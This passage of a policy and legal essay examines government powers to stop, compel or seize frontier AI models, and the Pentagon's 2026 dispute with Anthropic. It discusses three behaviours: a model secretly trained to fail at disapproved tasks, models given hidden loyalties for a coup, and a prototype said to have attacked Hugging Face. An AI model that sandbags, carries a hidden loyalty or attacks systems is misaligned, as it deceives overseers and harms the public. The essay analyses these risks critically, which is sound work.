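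Officials could in theory also use Title I to stop AI development. They could order a developer to put other work ahead of training a dangerous model, or allocate chips only to companies that met safety conditions. The Institute for Law & AI memo describes both uses as unprecedentedly aggressive. To uphold either use, a court would have to accept that a law Congress passed to increase production also allows the president to prevent it.

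Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Such an agreement could cover a joint pause or an agreed pace for training runs. The Institute for Law & AI memo suggests that this could allow safety cooperation that fear of antitrust enforcement has discouraged. The defence covers only what companies do to carry out an approved agreement, not any earlier coordination. Companies would also have to consent, so an agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join.

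Most of the DPA, though not section 708, expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* notes that the second lapse removed the authority to issue new priority ratings. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gave the expiry date as 30 September. A spending law that Trump signed on 2 September moved it to 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The Act is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but most of it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

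The administration is actively using the Act. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that on 22 October Trump invoked Title III, which provides loans, purchases and subsidies, to support oil production. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the expiring powers until 2031 and limit Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would be weak, because the president can declare a national emergency alone.

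### Taking over an operation

Title II of the DPA, as enacted in 1950, also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. No current statute plainly allows the president to seize a developer's servers and run them. The Institute for Law & AI memo lists section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take control of certain radio stations and transmitting devices in a national emergency, among its less promising options. The government would have to read this radio provision very broadly to apply it to a data centre.

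President Truman tried to act without a statute in April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea and a strike was about to close the steel mills, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the industry. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Two statutes, including Title II of the DPA, allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

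Courts still judge presidential power by the concurring opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case. Jackson thought the answer depended on what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the president's act, his power is at its greatest and a challenger will usually lose.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events.
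- If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and chosen other methods. A president who seized an AI company today would face a similar difficulty, since Congress once gave presidents a requisition power and then let it lapse. The president's legal case would be stronger if the developer's system were attacking the country at that moment, because the Constitution gives presidents some power to repel attacks. That power might justify a brief emergency measure, such as cutting off a building's electricity for a night, but not running the company for a year.

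### When a statute is too vague

Most orders to developers will cite some statute, so the argument will be about whether its wording covers the order. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, which courts will not infer from broad or old language. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to limit what the Environmental Protection Agency could require of power stations.

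In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but six justices held that this did not include taxing them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the major questions doctrine as central to that decision. This slightly overstates its role, because only Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices in the majority relied on it, while the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The dissenters thought the doctrine had no place in foreign affairs, and the government would surely use that argument to defend an order about AI exports.

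A court first uses the major questions doctrine to decide whether a statute covers the order. If one does, the order belongs in Jackson's first group. If none does, the president has to defend the order under one of the other two groups, where presidential authority is weaker.

### Does a foreigner's prompt count as an export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks a model on a server in Virginia to find a bug in her code. The model runs in Virginia and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The June order treated Anthropic as needing an export licence to give her access to the model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as a move from controlling transfers of technology to controlling the mere use of a model.

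Export controls have long covered intangible things such as software and technical knowledge, which gives the government a reasonable starting point. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. On this view, a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability that the controls exist for, and if a jailbreak might give foreigners hacking skills, the cautious course is to suspend access first and settle the technical merits later. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that if a model is validly subject to export controls, providing it to a foreigner abroad needs a licence, and global firms might have to sort their own staff by citizenship.

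But it is unclear what the developer has exported. The weights are the most natural thing to treat as the controlled item, and they never leave Virginia. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that makes this point about a foreign national who prompts a model on American servers. The programmer cannot copy the model, inspect it or run it herself.

When a model answers a user abroad, the text of its answer crosses the border, and some text is controlled technology. An answer that contained restricted missile designs could be an export, whether a person or a model wrote it. This would support controls on particular answers, which a developer could enforce with a classifier, but not a ban on helping with ordinary code.

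It is unclear whether existing export controls cover the use of a model as a service. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity over the internet, but a model supplies skill as well as computing power. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the existing law fell short. However, Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

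Foreign employees of the developer are a different case, because an engineer who handles the weights can learn how the model works and might be able to copy it. That is close to what the deemed-export rule is meant to prevent. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Applying it to those with access to the weights was probably the easiest part to defend, if the model was a controlled item.

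The major questions doctrine makes the claim over ordinary users harder to defend. If use of a hosted program is an export, Commerce could decide by private letter which foreigners may use almost any American online service. Courts would expect Congress to grant such a power clearly. The government could reply that it restricted only two models from one company, and did so for national security reasons, on which courts often defer. But the order led to a shutdown for every customer, including Americans, which weakens that reply.

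If the 2018 Act does not cover the programmer's access, the order falls into one of Jackson's categories of weaker presidential power. The Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, so the president would have little independent authority. IEEPA might authorize the order, but Congress expressly withheld that power for informational materials, which might include a model's answers.

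On balance, existing law gives the government a good case for controlling transfers of model weights, a fair case for controlling specific dangerous outputs, and a doubtful case for controlling all foreign use of a hosted model. No judge has ruled on the last of these.

The best chance so far came from a lawsuit that an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, filed in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The California company makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company could not regain ground lost in so fast a field. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint argued that the directive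 exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. It also raised the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against its enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic took no part in the case.

The government then rescinded the directive, and Legion dropped its claims within days (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case ended without settling the legal question. A time limit on an emergency order protects the company, but an order that ends within three weeks may never come before a judge, and officials can then use the same untested legal theory again.

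### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers written specifically for general-purpose AI models. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. A developer that put its model on the European market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to meet the duties these powers enforce.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can use outside experts and can demand access through a software interface or to the source code. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask the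 developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are called requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission needs more evidence to order a developer to reduce a systemic risk than the US government needs to use its powers. It must first have carried out an evaluation that gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The Article does not repeat this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, which the Commission can order "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before any order, and the Commission can make the developer's promises in that dialogue binding.

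This approach is sensible for a danger that develops over months, but it could be too slow for the Friday evening case because the Act has no special procedure for ordering a general-purpose model offline within hours. Withdrawal and recall are also remedies for products on the market, so they would have been a poor fit for the internal OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The Act leaves military and national security uses to the member states.

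### Australia

Australia's law goes furthest towards letting a government take over. Part 3A of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, added in 2021, is a last resort for serious incidents that affect assets such as power grids, hospitals and data storage services. Before using it, the home affairs minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or national security. The minister must also conclude that no other regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

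The minister can then authorise officials to demand information or to direct a company to do or stop doing something. The minister can authorise a direction only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to resolve the incident, and the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. If a direction would not work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene in the company's systems, but the prime minister and the defence minister must agree. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

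The unwilling-or-unable test would prevent many disputes. If a similar rule had applied in the Friday evening case, officials would first have had to tell the engineers what they feared and see how the engineers responded. A developer that tightened its filter within the hour would be neither unwilling nor unable, unless the tighter filter was clearly inadequate. The test is less useful when the two sides disagree about the facts, because a company that sees no serious danger will look unwilling to an official who does. Under the Australian Act, a minister still has to judge which steps are reasonable.

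It is doubtful that much of this would apply to a frontier developer. The Act does not list AI models as a kind of critical infrastructure, and it excludes assets to the extent they are outside Australia. If an American model on American servers were causing problems at an Australian power company, the minister could direct the company to disconnect from it, but would need the US government's help or the developer's voluntary cooperation to shut the model down.

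### The United Kingdom

The British equivalent, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is broader. It lets the government make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. Emergencies under the Act include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting supplies of energy, money or health care. The need must be urgent, and the regulations must be proportionate to it. Ministers must also be satisfied that existing law would be too slow, too uncertain or not effective enough.

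Within those limits, the regulations can prohibit activities and requisition or destroy property, so they could cover a stop order, a supply order or a takeover of a data centre. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. These time limits are much tighter than those in American emergency law. Governments have been reluctant to use the Act. They did not use Part 2 even for Covid-19, and passed separate legislation instead.

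Ministers have sought narrower powers over technology companies. Since 2021 they have been able to direct telecoms companies to limit or remove equipment from vendors they consider a national security risk, as they did with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give national security directions to a wider group that includes data centres, cloud providers and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. The bill does not name AI developers, but a company that hosts a model in Britain might count as a cloud provider. If it did not, a minister could still direct the data centre that runs the model.

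## Civilian control of the military and its application to AI developers

A developer's engineers may believe that obeying an order would be dangerous even when it is plainly lawful. Armies have long had the same problem, because generals usually know more about war than the politicians who command them, but democracies still let the politicians decide. Three American scholars wrote the best-known accounts of how this should work, and they disagree about how closely politicians should be involved in professional matters.

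### Three theories of civilian control

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington treated officers as professionals, like doctors, with a specialised skill in managing organised violence and a duty to use it for society. He described two ways to keep them obedient. Under *subjective control*, a civilian group, such as a ruling party, makes the officers share its politics. Under *objective control*, the government gives officers autonomy within their professional sphere, and in return they stay out of politics and carry out whatever policy it chooses. Politicians decide whether to fight and for what purpose, while officers decide how to fight. Huntington expected this arrangement to produce better armies as well as safer ones, because officers who don't need to court politicians can concentrate on their work.

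The bargain limits both sides. Huntington thought that an officer had to carry out a foolish policy, but that professional standards could justify disobeying an absurd order on a purely military matter. His example was Hitler's habit, late in the Second World War, of deciding whether individual battalions should advance or retreat. Applied to AI, objective control would leave testing and training to the engineers and the choice of uses to the government. Many decisions, however, involve both technical and policy judgments. Engineers can measure how often a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

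Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), leaves decisions about acceptable risk to civilians. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal who hires an agent, as a homeowner hires a builder who knows more about the job and may want something different from it. Civilians are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. The agent can "work", by doing what the civilians want, or "shirk". Officers who shirk are usually doing what they think best rather than being lazy, perhaps by delaying or by exaggerating the drawbacks of an option they dislike.

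Feaver modeled this as a formal game, which a simple inequality can approximate. Let *g* be what officers gain by following their own preference, *q* the probability that civilians catch and punish them, and *c* what they lose if punished. Officers who weigh only these things will shirk when *g* is greater than *qc*. Civilians can get more obedience by monitoring more closely (which raises *q*), punishing more harshly (which raises *c*), or choosing officers who already agree with them (which lowers *g*).

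Feaver also argues that civilians should prevail even when they are less informed, because they have a "right to be wrong". Officers can estimate how likely an attack is and what it would take to prevent one, but they cannot determine from expertise alone how much risk a society should run. Voters can remove a politician, but not a general, who judges this badly. An officer who quietly blocks a bad decision may save lives, but also takes the decision away from voters. Officers may still argue beforehand, as forcefully as they like, that the decision is bad.

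Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) is a study of four wartime leaders, Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all ignored Huntington's boundary. In 1941, for example, Churchill learned of a British staff exercise in which several German divisions landed within about two days, and he demanded to know how the planners thought the Germans would manage it. Cohen calls this kind of exchange an "unequal dialogue". Both sides speak bluntly and repeatedly, but nobody doubts that the politician will decide. By asking questions, the leader learns whether the experts have good reasons for their view and often discovers that they disagree among themselves.

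Cohen chose four leaders who won their wars, which makes close questioning look safer than it is. Hitler also questioned his generals closely, and he lost. Close questioning also requires a politician with time to learn the subject. In the Friday evening case, an official might ask what share of harmful requests the safeguards stop and how the engineers know, but would gain little without understanding the answers. Huntington, Feaver and Cohen would probably all let the official decide whether to withdraw the model, though none of them was writing about companies.

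### Advice and command in American law

Since the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has been the principal military adviser to the president and the defence secretary. The Chairman outranks every other officer but commands no forces. The other chiefs, most of whom lead one of the armed services, can submit advice that differs from the Chairman's, and the Chairman must present it with his own. A chief can also make recommendations to Congress after informing the defence secretary.

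Military orders run from the president to the defence secretary, and then to the combatant commanders, the officers who direct operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare. The president may send orders through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but this gives the Chairman no power to command.

A member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who thinks an attack will fail can put the objection on record but cannot stop the attack. The president can overrule the chiefs but will find it hard to claim later that nobody gave a warning. Developers' safety staff have no equivalent right to be heard, so an official can order a company to withdraw a model without consulting its engineers.

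### Are developers like officers?

The argument that developers should obey the government as officers do has four premises:

- Frontier models are becoming instruments of military force.
- In a democracy, elected leaders must have the final word over such instruments, even when they are wrong.
- Developers have the kind of expert knowledge of these instruments, and control over them, that officers have over the armed forces.
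- People in that position owe the government candid advice and then obedience.

If all four hold, a developer that objects to an order should say so and comply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used much the same reasoning in February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his statement that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces.

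Frontier models are becoming military instruments. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support American operations in the Iran war. But the same models also have civilian uses, such as helping people with their tax returns. Armies also depend on electricity and telephones, and those industries don't operate under the rules of military obedience. The analogy to civilian control of the military therefore fits orders to supply models for military use much better than an order to stop a model whose users are mostly civilians.

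Elected leaders must have the final word, but the president is not the only elected leader. Congress pays for the armed forces and makes rules for them, and the right to be wrong that Feaver describes belongs to civilians who act within the law. No statute requires AI companies to let the Pentagon use their models for every lawful purpose. Hegseth made that demand in a memorandum issued on 9 January 2026. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress lets the secretary decide what to buy and on what terms, but a company that rejects those terms has not defied Congress.

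Developers resemble officers most in having knowledge that the government lacks. They have trained and tested their models, and the government often has no other source for what they learned. In Feaver's model, *q* is low because officials may not notice when a developer's advice is self-serving. A president who doubts one general can ask another whom the government has also trained and paid, but there are only a few frontier developers, and each can keep its test results private.

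Officials know less about AI models than developers do, which is a good reason for the government to demand more information and build its own expertise, but not a reason for developers to defer to them. The Pentagon does have some means of checking models, since it and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operations. Developers, for their part, know little about war. An engineer may know how often a model misidentifies a target in tests, but not how often the exhausted 20-year-old it would replace does.

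The weakest premise is that developers owe obedience, because companies have not made the bargain that military officers make. An officer swears to support and defend the Constitution, accepts a commission and gives up ordinary freedoms in return for a career, a pension and legal protection for killing in war. For example, commissioned officers can face a court martial for contemptuous words about the president, while the First Amendment protects a company's chief executive who says the same things.

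Company directors also answer to shareholders. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. The profit motive is a reason to be sceptical of a developer's safety claims, both when it calls a model ready for release and when it refuses a customer. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's immediate financial incentive was to agree. It told the California court that, by its own estimate, the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. However, it may also have expected a principled refusal to impress other customers and potential recruits.

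AI developers are more like arms manufacturers than military officers, because a supplier may decline a contract but an officer cannot pick missions. An aircraft maker tells the air force how fast a plane can safely fly, and the air force can exceed that limit at its own risk. It would be odd for the maker to specify which wars the plane may fight in, but it can refuse to sell the plane.

The argument thus supports a duty to give the government honest information, but it does not justify treating a refusal to sell as insubordination. The conclusion about refusals could change if the state came to depend on one company. If only one developer had a model that could defend the power grid, its freedom to refuse would give it power over the public, and Congress would have good reason to impose a duty to serve, as legislatures have done with utilities.

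### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed more uses, including offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision.

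In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening either to ban the model as a danger or to compel its supply as essential. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and depending on one is a problem for a military, but that would not justify a ban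 until the Pentagon had a replacement.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Sources give different dates for the designation because Hegseth announced it on 27 February but did not sign the formal determinations until 3 March, which is therefore the legal date. A letter informing the company arrived on 4 March, and Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March.

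OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance, and not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept its own safeguards and assigned staff with security clearances to the work. After public criticism, it added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just replaced his company.

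The two companies' limits sound alike, but OpenAI's depend on Pentagon policy. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's limit allows uses that Anthropic's would have prohibited. OpenAI's limit could also weaken if the policy changes. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the rules in force when the parties signed it.

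### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues first that the public must be able to hold somebody responsible for military decisions, because those decisions kill people. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. Citizens disagree about how far to automate weapons and how much surveillance to allow. When a company run by someone unelected, such as Amodei, adds its own limits, it settles those questions for everyone. If every supplier did so, commanders would have to plan around many different sets of private rules.

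Officials also feared that Anthropic's limits could cause problems during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to the limits. A crew under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably worry about the next operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise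 the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical military technology creates too much uncertainty if it also reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argued for its limit on autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude, which it had trained and tested, was not reliable enough for this work. Language models make mistakes, which are more dangerous when no person is supervising. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. Armies expect manufacturers to tell them what a weapon cannot safely do, and would be right to blame one that sold a weapon it knew had a dangerous fault.

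On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for AI. Government agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Few people worried much about this when analysts had to read the records one at a time, but a model could combine them into a profile of every American. On this view, "all lawful uses" would permit a kind of surveillance that no legislature has considered and approved. Anthropic also did not ask the Pentagon to depend on the company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many.

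The reliability argument gives Anthropic a strong reason to warn the Pentagon and to refuse responsibility for accidents. It is a weaker reason for a prohibition, because the Pentagon can run its own tests and decide that the risk is worth taking. The surveillance argument depends much less on technical knowledge, and an engineer's opinion about privacy should carry no more weight than anyone else's. Anthropic's position ultimately rests on a supplier's ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. The Pentagon's accountability argument is a very good reason to buy from another supplier but does little to justify also punishing Anthropic.

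How much power the limits gave Anthropic also depends on how they worked. The usage policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model it had already delivered. Refusals trained into a model, however, can take effect during an operation, and the user cannot override them by accepting the risk. The appeals court relied heavily on this kind of training. A developer that sells to the military could address much of the Pentagon's concern by putting its limits in the contract, disclosing every trained refusal and letting the buyer test for others.

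### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California trial court | Suspended the designation under the defence purchasing statute, along with the wider bans |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 supply-chain Act |
| 27 August | California trial court | Gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims |
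| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one |

In April the D.C. Circuit judges were reluctant to interfere during an active war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Judge Lin's March order in California had partly avoided that problem because it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

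The final rulings differ most sharply over why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. They acted only when the talks broke down, so the majority concluded that they acted because of the company's refusal and that its speech played no part.

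Judge Lin interpreted much the same events differently. The two limits had been in place for years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and recorded no concern about its reliability. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin found it hard to believe that officials would write this to a company they thought might sabotage military software.

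Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from it, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later retreated from that position, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, which helps reconcile the two outcomes. The two accounts of motive are harder to reconcile, but Judge Lin's fits more of the evidence, especially Michael's memorandum.

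The courts also disagreed about urgency. Judge Lin found nothing that justified punishing the company before hearing from it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. The majority also accepted that ending all use of Claude was more practical than examining its uses system by system. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing software takes time, so a long transition does not prove there was no danger, but giving the company a week's notice would have added little delay.

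Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the 2018 Act to hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that openly enforced a restriction officials disliked. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials supported a rehearing. They argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion and supplied the reasons afterwards, and that developers would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard could get them blacklisted.

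As of early December 2026, the Pentagon's ban under the 2018 Act still applies to its own systems and to contractors' work for the department. Judge Lin's judgment against the other designation and the wider bans also stands. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit is pending.

The Pentagon has not softened its public position. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that its terms prohibited weapons development. But RedState's account of the September ruling, which is favourable to the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed.

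### When refusal is legitimate

American service members commit a crime if they disobey a lawful order. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, they must presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. The presumption does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners. Huntington thought that when a politician and an officer disagree about what the law allows, the officer should accept a court's decision if one is available and otherwise judge for himself. He thought private conscience would rarely justify disobeying a lawful order.

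A developer should also refuse a plainly illegal order, such as one to help an official spy on political opponents. If the order's legality is only doubtful, the developer should ask a judge rather than rely on its own reading of the law, because it usually has lawyers and at least a few hours, which a soldier under fire does not.

Declining to sell needs less justification, because a company has no duty to sell until it signs a contract or a statute imposes one. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. A company that declines should do so openly and early, and not abandon a customer in the middle of an operation. Anthropic met this standard in its dealings with the Pentagon, at least on the evidence before the California court.

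Many people with long experience of military obedience did not see Anthropic's refusal as a threat to it. Newsday reports that 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the army, navy and air force, supported the company in court. Their support is not evidence of how the 2018 Act should be read, but it suggests that the analogy between developers and officers is far from obvious to people who know the military well.

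A company that receives a binding order can comply and sue at the same time. This is generally the right response to a stop order, such as the one Anthropic obeyed in June, because the developer can switch the model back on if it wins. If it disobeys and turns out to be wrong about the danger, the harm may be permanent. With a supply order, complying can itself cause permanent harm. If Claude picks the wrong target and people are killed, a court victory a month later will not help them. A developer that receives a supply order it thinks is dangerous should therefore be able to get a judge's decision before the order takes effect, unless officials can show that waiting would lead to deaths.

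Individual engineers can also resign. Many scholars of civil-military relations discourage generals from resigning in protest, because a popular general can use the threat of resignation to overrule an elected government. Engineers rarely have that kind of influence. But when one resigns, the state or the company loses someone who understood the danger, and the replacement may be less inclined to object.

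Secret refusal is never legitimate. Suppose a developer agreed to supply a model without limits, then secretly trained it to fail at tasks its staff disapproved of. Commanders would be relying on a tool its makers knew was defective, and voters could not judge a decision they had never heard about. The Pentagon told the California court that it feared this, though Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic intended it. A government that punishes open refusal gives staff who would otherwise object openly a reason to refuse in secret.

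### AI and the seizure of power

Illegal orders have always needed people to carry them out, which gives soldiers an unofficial check on their leaders. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems would need fewer people to cooperate.

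They identify three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly build AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone with access to the training process might give a model a hidden loyalty, and that loyalty could remain undetected as other organisations adopted the model. Or a small group might have exclusive access to systems that are far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

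This argument concerns systems more capable and more widely deployed than today's, and it includes no reliable estimate of how likely such a coup is. There is also no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon wanted Claude for this purpose. Even so, Anthropic's two limits concern abilities that a leader planning a coup would want, because the leader could use mass surveillance to find opponents and autonomous weapons to attack them without a soldier's consent. A general power to make developers remove safeguards would be dangerous in such a leader's hands, even if it had been created for good reasons.

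The opposite worry is that executives could hold a veto over elected governments. If AI systems did most of the work of an army or a tax office, a company could paralyse the state by withdrawing its model, or threaten to do so to win contracts or block a law. Davidson and his co-authors also count company leaders among the people who might seize power, and these leaders are best placed to build a hidden loyalty into a model. Competition currently keeps this power small. OpenAI, for example, agreed to supply the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The power would grow if one developer moved far ahead of the others.

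Some precautions help against both dangers. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. They also want developers' model specifications and government contracts to include rules against helping with coups. With several providers, no single company can paralyse the state, and a leader has to get past more than one set of safeguards. Hegseth's January memorandum weakens the second benefit because it requires the same "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. The Pentagon would have several suppliers, but none could refuse a use the administration considered lawful.

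Congress could write limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance into law. A developer that followed those limits would then be obeying elected lawmakers, and a president who wanted to exceed them would have to ask Congress to change the law.

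## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department issued the company a stop order, based on a report that Anthropic thought showed very little. Anthropic complied within five hours, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. The US government had never before forced a frontier model off the market.

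### The release

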